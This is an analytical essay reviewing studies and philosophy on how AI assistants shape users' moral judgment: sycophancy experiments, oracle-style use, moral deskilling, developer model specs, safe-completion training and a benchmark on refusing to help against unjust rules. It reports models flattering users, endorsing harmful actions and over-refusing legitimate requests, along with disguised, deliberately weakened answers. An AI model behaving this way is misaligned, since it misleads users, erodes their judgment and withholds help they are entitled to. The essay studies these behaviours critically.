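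The researchers found potential for harm in the December conversations, but no case in which Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgments. They could detect a distortion only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation, so they may have missed some. Sharma and colleagues also point out that deferring to someone doesn't always mean losing your own values. If the father asks whether he is wrong, hears that he is, and agrees after thinking about it, the conversation hasn't harmed him.

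The first filter also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the study provides little evidence about the people guardrails are mainly meant to stop.

### Why the habit may spread

Users seem to like these conversations. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and the same users might have been just as pleased with an assistant that helped them decide for themselves.

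If developers train models on such ratings, they could end up rewarding models for making people's moral decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts and a model that scores replies for training. Choosing the replies with the highest scores did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

The researchers also checked more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. But people choose when to leave a rating. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people have a reason to leave a complaint, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

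### Asking an oracle

Following the same people over several years gives better evidence of a trend. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares some users of language models with the ancient Greeks who took their questions to Delphi. People use a model as an oracle when they ask it to settle a personal question that has no agreed answer. The paper divides such questions into four tasks and, for each, distinguishes asking for a verdict from asking for help reaching one.

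The table applies their scheme to the father, using invented questions. The last column gives the share of real requests that treated the model as an oracle, from two public conversation collections totaling about 68,000 prompts.

| Task | Uses the model as an oracle | Asks for help with his own thinking | Oracle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | "Is my daughter hiding something?" | "What might explain why she's so secretive?" | Over 90% |
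| Judging | "Is it wrong to read her messages?" | "What would other parents say for and against it?" | Over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I install the app?" | "What are my options?" | 44–45% |
| Expressing himself | "Write her a message about this." | "Make my message gentler." | 52–56% |

When people ask a chatbot to judge something, they nearly always want a judgment rather than the considerations on each side. The judging category includes predictions as well as ethical questions. Most prompts in both collections did not ask a personal question.

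In the larger collection, which covers April 2023 to May 2024, the overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly. Requests for judgments grew as a share of personal questions, but the increase was no longer statistically significant when each user counted equally.

To get a longer record, Cheng and colleagues asked people to donate their chat histories. Fifty-two Americans donated 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. When a given person asked a personal question, the odds that they treated the model as an oracle, asking it for a verdict, rose by 40 percent a year. Someone who asked for a verdict in half of their personal questions one year would therefore do so in about 58 percent the next.

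Oracle requests did not grow significantly as a share of these people's requests, partly because they asked for less ghost-writing. But people's total use doubled every year, so the number of oracle requests rose quickly. The roles of interpreting situations and making decisions clearly grew, while the role of judging right and wrong did not clearly grow. The donated histories therefore show people handing over more personal decisions, which is not quite the same as handing over moral judgment.

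### Seeing the record

Before seeing an analysis of their own histories, the donors guessed how they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common kind of request. As a group, they guessed that asking for different perspectives on a moral or similar question was the second most common of the eight kinds, but it ranked seventh.

Two thirds of the participants said the analysis surprised them. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Another said they doubted themselves a lot and worried about doing or saying the wrong thing. Nineteen said they intended to use AI less as an oracle. Twenty-three thought they used it more than they would like, and 25 thought their use was about right.

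The researchers' wording may have encouraged these reactions. They described the two kinds of request to donors as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of the first. The donors were also a select group, because most of the 139 people who qualified for the study never finished it. Nobody has checked whether the 19 changed their habits.

When donors were asked what they wanted from an AI, 24 chose an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and only six leaned towards being told what to do. These answers don't fit their requests or the thumbs-up ratings very well. People may want to think for themselves in general but still want an answer when they have a problem.

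### An assistant that takes the user's side

Chatbots often agree with or flatter their users, when telling them uncomfortable truths might improve their behaviour. This tendency, called sycophancy, is close to the opposite of a refusal, because the user gets approval as well as help.

Myra Cheng also led the main experiments on the moral effects of sycophancy, which *Science* published in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models three sets of prompts. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models took their side 51 percent of the time.

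The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature. On ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed what the user had done or planned 48 percent more than people did. Cheng and colleagues report an overall difference of 49 percent. This matches the average of the three results, so it is probably a gap in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed about 87 percent of actions on ordinary advice, compared with 39 percent for people.

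Those models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. Willison (2026) quotes a more recent Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations about personal guidance and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Anthropic found that, after further training, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy in relationship advice as Opus 4.6. This suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy when they try. Anthropic used a different test, though, so its results don't show how far the gap between models and people has closed.

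### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on people in three experiments. In two, participants imagined being someone the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

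| Experiment | People | Sure of being right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. The second experiment is also a replication of the first, though the same team ran it and used the same kind of story.

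When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the AI, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody followed up to see whether anyone repaired a real relationship.

The results bear more directly on moral judgment than on moral motivation. A man convinced that he did nothing wrong sees no reason to apologise, even if he cares about doing right as much as before. One possible cause is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view. An assistant could have the same effect on the father by writing at length about his worries and hardly mentioning his daughter.

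It is less certain that people's judgment got worse in the third experiment, because no outsider assessed who was wrong in the real conflicts, as the forum had for the imagined ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for fairly minor conflicts in which blame was unclear. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a critical chatbot could have made them feel guilty for no reason.

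Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. They trusted it 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but this did not protect them from its influence.

### No neutral assistant

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so the difference between the groups could mean that flattery made people worse, that criticism made them better, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

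That fits the worry that users will treat an assistant's help as permission. An assistant that never objects therefore influences users too, so it can't serve as a neutral baseline for judging what refusals do to them. An experiment comparing refusals with plain answers would also need a group that faced the same temptation without asking an assistant.

The results are fairly encouraging for assistants that object. In most of the persuasion experiments, people judged strangers' conduct and had nothing at stake. Here, people who heard criticism of their own behaviour still ended up more willing to make amends than people who heard praise. If criticism had mainly provoked reactance, they should have been less willing. But the critical chatbot didn't withhold anything, and these people had come to discuss who was right. Someone who only wants instructions may be less receptive.

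However, disagreement does not seem to make people less dependent on verdicts. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 1,015 Americans used a chatbot for three weeks. Oracle requests made up 5.4 percent of messages to a sycophantic version, 5.5 percent to one that contradicted people, and 4.4 percent to one that did neither. People may ask for opinions more often when a chatbot is opinionated, whether it agrees or disagrees with them.

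### Answers and hints in mathematics

None of these studies tested whether people who get verdicts from an AI become worse at judging without it. The closest good evidence comes from school mathematics, where researchers can take the AI away and set a test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes such a trial. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

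Some students practised with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not the answer, and some without AI. Then they all took a test on their own. The American broadcaster KQED reports how the two ChatGPT groups did compared with the students who had no AI.

| Practised with | Problems solved in practice | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% worse |
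| A tutor that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary version as a "crutch". The hints largely prevented the damage but brought no lasting benefit, despite large gains in practice. Students who had used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani works.

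The same thing could happen to moral judgment, and philosophers who worry about moral deskilling expect it to. But the comparison needs care, because the students were practising particular topics for a few hours, and ChatGPT could do most of that practice for them. An adult has made moral decisions for decades and makes more every day without consulting anyone. One verdict about his daughter's messages is unlikely to weaken the father's judgment much. Someone who asked an assistant about every quarrel for months would probably be at greater risk.

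Mathematics also has agreed answers. A teacher can give a hint towards a known solution, then test whether the student can find it alone. When an assistant suggests that the father think about how his daughter would feel, it is already leaning towards one side. If he becomes more independent and reaches a different conclusion, there is no agreed answer to show whether his judgment has improved.

Mistakes in ethics also do more harm. A student who gets a practice equation wrong hurts nobody, but if the father learns by trial and error, his errors hurt his daughter. That is a reason to give him a clear verdict in some cases, even if he would learn more by working it out himself.

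### Withholding a verdict is not refusing help

The hint-giving tutor withheld the answer but kept helping. An assistant that refuses on moral grounds usually gives the father the answer, that reading his daughter's messages would be wrong, and then stops helping him. The refusal may protect his daughter, but if people need practice to maintain their judgment, it is a poor way to make him think.

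An assistant could instead help him weigh what his daughter would lose against what he might prevent, without saying who is right. Cheng and colleagues tried to make models reply more like this. Telling a model that the user wanted to work the matter out for himself made it less likely to give a verdict. When the large commercial models weren't told the user's goal, they guessed about half the time that he wanted a quick answer.

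Extra training also reduced verdicts in four smaller models. Cheng and colleagues then showed 198 people pairs of replies, one with a verdict and one without, from a retrained model. People preferred the reply without a verdict 46 percent of the time. They chose it 53 percent of the time when asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, which is close enough to half that it could easily be chance. The researchers did not test whether the new replies actually helped people think.

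Withholding a verdict also does nothing by itself to prevent harm. The father could talk with the assistant, weigh his daughter's privacy carefully, decide to spy on her anyway and then ask how to do it. The assistant would then have to choose between respecting his decision and protecting her.

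## The argument that people must be free to do wrong

If the assistant refuses in order to protect the daughter, the father may lose a chance to hold back by his own choice. Some philosophers think nobody can be good without such chances. They developed this argument while debating a device far more powerful than any chatbot.

In 2012, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, who had argued for improving people's morals with drugs, published the idea of a device they called the God Machine. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes it as a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts but normally doesn't interfere with them. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine changes his mind or makes him forget the idea within nanoseconds, without his noticing. It doesn't intervene in petty theft, because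 Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents a greater evil.

They don't claim that the machine would improve anyone's moral motivation. Milder barriers don't necessarily improve it either. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that a person may keep an immoral motive when something merely stops him from acting on it.

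### Freedom to fall

The bioethicist John Harris finds the God Machine horrific. His objection starts from a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) writes that "there is no virtue in doing what you must" and argues that someone who cannot choose wrong cannot choose good either.

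Harris does not object to discouraging wrongdoing. He credits education, public disapproval and legislation with greatly reducing racism. These give people reasons to behave well but leave them able to behave badly, whereas the God Machine takes away that ability.

Persson and Savulescu reply with a thought experiment based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. A man considers doing something wrong but decides against it after thinking it over. He doesn't know that a mechanism in his brain would have forced that decision if he had leaned the other way. The mechanism never switched on, so he decided for the same reasons as someone without it would, and he seems to deserve the same credit. Likewise, a man who stays in a room because he likes it there, and never tries the door, stays freely even if someone has locked it.

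Harris replies in *Moral Blindness* (2016) with a case in which the authorities have cancelled your passport without telling you. He argues that you have lost something even if you never try to travel. That seems right, but a person can lose a freedom without noticing and still act for good reasons, so the case doesn't refute the point about the locked room. Harris himself says that being good means choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong, and the man with the idle mechanism made that kind of choice.

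If a father decides against spying before he consults an assistant, the guardrail plays no part in his decision, just as the locked door plays no part in the decision of the man who never tries it. But guardrails, unlike the God Machine, are visible, so some users may come to rely on them instead of their own judgment. The thought experiment can't rule that out, because it works only if the barrier doesn't affect people's thinking.

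### The victims

Persson and Savulescu also reply that the freedom to do grave wrong causes too much suffering. People could still learn from their lesser wrongs, such as tax evasion, and whatever a torturer might learn isn't worth what his victim suffers. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes parents abusing their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who also warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, because moral behaviour matters regardless of how free it is.

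This is convincing for murder and torture, but less so for smaller wrongs. Many requests that assistants refuse are much less serious than murder, and even the God Machine would let the father install his spying app.

The God Machine's defenders also have to say who would control it. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases, though it could never legalise the killing of innocent people. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, doubts that this kind of power is compatible with freedom. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave still isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow thinks the machine would dominate people in the same way, even those it never had to stop.

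An AI company has much less power than that, since its users can go elsewhere. Sparrow's comparison with moral education is more useful for judging refusals. A teacher must be able to give reasons for a rule, and a pupil with better reasons may change the teacher's mind. Someone who applies a technical control only needs to know whether it works. Even a kindly worded refusal is closer to a technical control than to education unless the father's reasons can change the assistant's answer.

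### From locks to character

A Canadian copyright dispute led to a more practical version of Harris's worry. In *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue*, Kerr (2010) examined software locks that control what people can do with digital material, when the government wanted to outlaw breaking them. Kerr points out that locks permit actions as well as prevent them, so whoever holds the keys can decide in advance what everyone else may do. He argues that if such locks spread widely with the state's backing, people would lose some of their ability and desire to develop practical wisdom, the skill of judging what to do in particular circumstances, which he thinks they need to become virtuous.

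The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has a similar concern about criminal law. *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* cites his work on technologies that support or replace legal rules, such as supermarket trolleys that stop working when someone tries to take them out of bounds. Brownsword objects that people no longer have to consider what they ought to do, only what they can do. An honest shopper and a thief both leave the trolley behind, and neither does so because stealing is wrong.

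Together, these arguments come to something like this:

1. People develop good moral character by practising moral choices.
2. They can practise only if they have real options, including wrong ones.
3. Technical locks remove the wrong options.
4. So technical locks keep people from developing good moral character.

The claim about practice comes from Aristotle, who thought people become just by acting justly, as they become builders by building. But he also thought that acting unjustly makes people unjust. If the father reads his daughter's messages for a year and she never finds out, the practice makes him better at spying. Good character can also come from sources other than practice. Harris recommends a good upbringing, wide reading and imagining oneself in other people's place, none of which requires an opportunity to hurt anyone.

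People need options to practise moral reasoning, but the options needn't include grave wrongs. Someone deciding how much to give to charity has to weigh the cause, her other obligations and what she can afford, even if stealing is impossible. A father who could not spy on his daughter would still have to decide whether to confront her, limit her phone use or trust her. People rarely have to think hard about whether to commit murder, but they do have to think about doubtful cases, so the argument counts more against refusing doubtful requests than against refusing monstrous ones.

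A single lock removes very little choice. The conclusion follows only if locks cover so much of life that people have too few choices left to practise on, which is why Kerr's argument concerns a widespread system. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, though a child presumably needs more than an adult. After decades of state control, East Germans in a payment game gave as generously as West Germans, which is a small piece of evidence that moral character can survive a good deal of restriction.

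### When a machine makes the decision

AI could also deprive people of practice in moral reasoning without forbidding anything. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea of moral deskilling in papers from 2013 and 2015. According to the summary of this line of thought in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026), technology can leave people with fewer chances to notice what matters morally, judge what to do and take responsibility for it. This can happen because a machine makes the decision, people defer to its judgment, or a screen distracts them. On this account, an assistant that settles every family quarrel could do more damage to its users' moral skills than one that occasionally refuses.

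The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman apply Aristotle's view of practical wisdom to this problem, and *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) explains their reasoning. Aristotle held that the distinctive function of human beings is to reason well, and that living well partly consists in doing so. If AI takes over decisions about hiring, loans and the distribution of resources, people lose some of the activity through which they become and remain good. Making the AI fairer or more accurate doesn't help, because people then have even less reason to decide for themselves.

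Yang thinks a sufficiently advanced AI could instead help people become wiser. He imagines an artificial moral agent that chooses its own ethical standards and acts on them in new situations. He argues that without consciousness it could not feel shame or compassion, and so could not fully grasp what matters morally or bear responsibility for its decisions. People would remain responsible, which gives them a strong reason to keep thinking.

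He relies on Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku's distinction between deferring to an adviser and heeding one, which means listening carefully and then deciding for oneself. Suppose the AI disagrees with a hospital committee's choice of who receives an organ. The members can correct their reasoning if the AI is right, and if it is wrong, they have practised finding the flaw in a sophisticated argument. The AI could also check records and estimate survival rates, leaving the committee more time for questions such as how to weigh length of life against its quality.

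Yang adds a calculation to show why people should keep the final say. An AI that makes the right moral judgment 95 percent of the time would get five judgments in a row right with a probability of

0.95⁵ = 77 percent

and ten in a row with a probability of only 60 percent. This assumes that its errors are independent and that a single one spoils the result. More importantly, the same sum applies to people. If the committee is right 90 percent of the time, its chance of getting five in a row right is 59 percent, so the calculation by itself gives no reason to prefer its judgment.

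A larger problem for Yang's argument is that people can be responsible for a decision without feeling responsible. He considers the objection that people will accept an AI's advice out of laziness, just as a tired person stays in his armchair even though he knows a walk would do him good. He answers that moral decisions have higher stakes. But Mensch and Ochasi, in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that using AI makes it easier to shift responsibility, which the psychologist Albert Bandura thinks is one of the ways people silence their consciences. The delegation experiments, in which many people let a machine cheat for them, fit that view better than Yang's, as does the fact that the Claude users who asked for moral verdicts seldom argued with them.

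A refusal is also a disagreement, and if it comes with reasons it could give people the kind of practice Yang has in mind.

### How much has anyone measured?

Žnidarič and colleagues looked for research on how digital technology might harm people's thinking and found 937 papers. Only 21 of the 584 empirical papers were about AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review found mostly conceptual and narrative work on moral deskilling. The one empirical study it describes, a classroom study without full random assignment, found a modest effect.

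The reviewers deliberately collected only evidence of harm and did not grade its quality, so their totals cannot show whether technology does more harm than good. Their database searches ended in August 2025. Still, they were looking for harm and found almost no measurements of moral deskilling, which suggests hardly anyone had tried to measure it.

Experiments on persuasion and flattery have measured how hearing an AI's opinion changes people's moral judgment, so Mensch and Ochasi go too far when they write that research has yet to examine how AI affects people as moral agents. But those experiments didn't measure deskilling. To do that, researchers would have to follow people who make fewer moral decisions because of AI and test whether they get worse at making them alone.

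### Withholding help is not a lock

The God Machine makes an act impossible, while a law, as Persson and Savulescu note, leaves it possible at the risk of punishment. An AI's refusal usually carries no punishment, so the father can still turn to a search engine and must decide whether to. Harris's objection hardly applies to him, because he is still free to do wrong.

Some acts, such as writing effective malware, are beyond most people without expert help. If every capable assistant refused to help with them, the refusals would prevent many people from doing them. But these acts can also have many victims, and the case for prevention is strongest for acts like that.

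It also matters whom a refusal protects. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. It may not force him for his own good, though others may warn him, argue with him or plead with him. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the danger and still wants to cross, Mill normally allows others only to warn him.

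Mill was writing about compulsion, and an assistant that declines to help compels nobody. A company therefore needs less justification for a refusal than a state needs for a ban. But Mill's distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others still affects how much the loss of practice should count. Suppose a healthy man asks how to fast for ten days. A refusal would be for his own good, which includes his judgment. Mill thought that people's moral powers, like their muscles, improve only with use, so if the refusal weakens the man's judgment, it undermines its own purpose. Mill's argument would favor a warning followed by an answer. A refusal that protects someone else can be justified even if it teaches the user nothing.

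The father's request seems to involve harm to others, since his daughter would lose her privacy. However, Mill did not extend his principle to children, whom adults may restrict for their own good. The father can claim that authority, and he may be right to use it if a stranger is pressing her to meet. He and the assistant would then both be trying to protect her, and we can't tell from Mill's principle which of them is right without knowing what danger she is in.

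## What developers tell their models about refusing

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave. A model may not know the circumstances behind a request, so the companies have to tell it how to respond when it doesn't. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) are the lead writers of *Claude’s Constitution*, a January 2026 document that Anthropic uses in training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, most recently revised on 29 October 2026. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives detailed rules on refusing. OpenAI has since replaced it but probably kept much of the thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

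### Respect without a lecture

Both companies treat excessive caution as a fault. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", and they think an unhelpful answer has a real downside even when it is justified. They also warn against moralising when nobody asked and against assuming bad intentions on thin evidence. In its 2025 text, OpenAI tells models not to shame or talk down to people when refusing, and to give even someone drawn to an extremist group the case against it without lecturing.

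One unusual reason Anthropic prefers judgment to strict rules is that rules could harm the model's character. Askell and colleagues fear that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, would learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about people. Frey makes a similar complaint about how rules designed for knaves affect citizens.

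Askell and colleagues write that Claude may voice concerns but should respect a user's decisions about "things within their own life and purview", and should care about the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards the user's autonomy, much as Mill would. This guidance would help the man who wants to fast for ten days more than the father, because the daughter's messages are not only her father's business.

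Under OpenAI's 2025 rules on intent, a model should assume the best and help if a user's purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer. It should never ask about the user's purpose to decide whether to refuse. For example, it should give the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius to someone who just asks for it, but not to someone who says they are buying explosives to fill one.

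The formula for the volume of a sphere is in any school textbook, so this refusal prevents almost nothing. OpenAI justifies it by saying that helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". The company evidently also worries that users take an assistant's help as approval. But the rule gives people a reason to hide their purposes. A father who admits that he wants to spy could get less help than one who asks only a technical question about copying messages between phones.

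The ban on asking about intent also conflicts with the wishes of some users and clinicians, who wanted chatbots to find out more before refusing. OpenAI has a point, because users can lie about their intent, and honest users may resent being asked. Under the 2025 rule, its models could still ask the father what has worried him so that they could help him better, but they could not ask in order to decide whether to give him the instructions.

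### Leaving the reasoning to the user

Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn programming. By that test, a father who asks Claude for a verdict on his daughter's privacy is relying on it too much only if he would not endorse the habit on reflection.

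OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the latest revision makes human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves. If models did that, they would counteract moral deskilling rather than cause it. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases.

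OpenAI has also explained why it ranks whose instructions count most instead of asking models to obey only instructions that are good for society. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the second approach would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a sensible worry, but the company can't avoid moral judgments entirely, because any rule about when to protect one person's privacy from another involves one.

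Developers' published aims are weak evidence of how their models behave. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules discouraged that.

### One policy for a thousand senders

Claude usually can't check who is writing, so Anthropic advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are harmless enough to fulfil even if most senders have bad intentions.

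Suppose 1,000 people write that they want to read their child's messages secretly. In this invented case, 995 are worried parents, and five are lying and want to stalk a former partner. Full instructions are worth 1 unit to each honest family, after subtracting what the child loses. Partial compliance, which explains parental controls but not how to hide them, is worth 0.6. Each stalker does 100 units of extra harm with full instructions and 10 with partial ones. Refusal brings no benefit and no extra harm, so it scores 0. The other totals are

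full help: 995 × 1 − 5 × 100 = 495

partial compliance: 995 × 0.6 − 5 × 10 = 547

Partial compliance has the highest total by a small margin. But some honest parents will feel distrusted. Suppose 80 percent of them feel this way after a refusal, 40 percent after partial compliance and none after full help, and that each parent who does loses 0.2 units. The total then falls by about 159 units for refusal and 80 for partial compliance. The table also shows the results if the stalkers could do a hundred times as much harm.

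| Harm per stalker with full instructions | Full help | Partial compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, ignoring distrust | **495** | 547 | 0 |
| 100, counting distrust | 495 | 467 | −159 |
| 10,000, ignoring distrust | −49,005 | −4,403 | 0 |
| 10,000, counting distrust | −49,005 | −4,483 | −159 |

Counting the harm from distrust makes full help the best policy in the milder case, and would do so for any harm above about 0.13 units per offended parent. In the dangerous case, refusal remains best by a wide margin. Hurt feelings are therefore a good reason to reconsider refusing mildly risky requests, but not to help with a weapon.

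The method's weakness is that nobody knows how many of the people sending a given request mean harm. The proportion probably also varies with the wording. Five in 1,000 might be about right for people asking about parental controls and far too low for people asking how to hide an app from the device's owner.

The calculation also treats the number of malicious senders as fixed, but refusals might change it. Some of the 995 may behave worse later if refusals crowd out their own motives for behaving well, and some of the five may give up if refusals make them think. Either effect could outweigh the distrust, but no experiment has shown whether refusals make people behave better or worse, or by how much.

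A refusal might be less insulting if the assistant explained that it was considering everyone who might send the same request. Students in the payment games minded a restriction less when they could see that it protected against someone else. The father might feel less accused if the assistant told him that stalkers ask the same question and that it can't tell them apart from parents. That would give him a true reason without assuming he hasn't thought about his daughter.

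### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this can fail. They asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when it began by asking how to light the compound.

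Their alternative, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, scores the reply. One grading model rates its safety s from 0 to 1, where 0 means a serious violation of the company's policy. Another rates its helpfulness h on the same scale. The reward in training is

r = h × s

Because the safety and usefulness scores are multiplied, a reply that is either dangerous or useless gets zero overall. If the scores were added, a fully useful but dangerous reply would get half the maximum, as would a fully safe but useless one.

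A reply can be directly helpful, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly helpful, by offering a good alternative or a clear, well-reasoned refusal. The table applies this distinction to the father's case, using invented scores and assuming that the company's policy forbids instructions for hidden monitoring.

| Reply to the father | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for a hidden app | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
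| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A reason, and help with monitoring his daughter knows about | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

This training rewards a model for giving reasons and alternatives. Yuan and colleagues first show it examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests something else. A user who plainly states that he wants to hurt someone should get a polite refusal even if he asks only for general information.

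The researchers trained two models that differed only in method, one using refusals and the other safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. The safe-completion model gave safer replies when a request could serve good or bad ends, and about equally safe replies otherwise. For malicious requests, its safe replies were more helpful than the other model's by more than one point on a four-point scale.

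They also compared o3 with GPT-5, although those models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's replies were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies were also less severe. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of them could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy mostly agreed.

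| Models compared | Replies rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

These are good results for safety and usefulness, though they come from the company that sells the models. They provide little evidence about users' morals, because the reviewers were judging replies to other people's requests and had not been refused anything themselves. On the four-point scale, a flat refusal scores 1 and a reply that only adds safety education or advice on wellbeing scores 2, so part of the gain on malicious requests could come from replies that lecture the user.

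The method at least lets the model be open about what it is doing. In the researchers' example, GPT-5 says which details it won't give and then offers other help. That is more honest than the disguised partial compliance that users rated so well. Anthropic likewise tells Claude not to pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Users may like an open refusal less, but the father learns from it that there is something to think about.

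Other researchers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to add explanations and safer alternatives when they refuse. Its own method is meant to improve the explanation without changing the decision to refuse.

### Rules that don't deserve to be obeyed

A kinder refusal can still be the wrong decision. *Blind Refusal* used 1,290 invented requests to test whether models help people get around good and bad rules. The bad rules failed in one of four ways: whoever imposed the rule had no right to, the rule itself was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status.

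The models declined 75.4 percent of the requests to break bad rules. They helped with the other 24.6 percent, compared with 4.2 percent of requests to break fair rules, so they did distinguish somewhat between the two. Danger doesn't explain most of the refusals. The models still declined 59.6 percent of the time when a helpful answer needed no hazardous knowledge.

Failing to notice the problem can't explain all of these refusals, since 56.5 percent of them included discussion of whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. The true figure is probably lower, because the AI judge that counted them found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Extra reasoning didn't make GPT-5.4 help more often. It helped with 9.7 percent of the requests when it reasoned at length first and 9.9 percent when it didn't.

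Claude and Gemini did best at taking a rule's legitimacy into account, which somewhat supports Anthropic's preference for judgment over strict rules. But no model gave plenty of help against bad rules while giving little against good ones.

"Declined" here includes sympathetic replies that suggest a lawyer or a formal complaint, as long as they don't explain how to break the rule. Many of these replies would probably earn a high reward under OpenAI's method. The researchers also removed requests for help with legitimate challenges, so the figures aren't evidence that models fail to help people who want to contest a rule openly.

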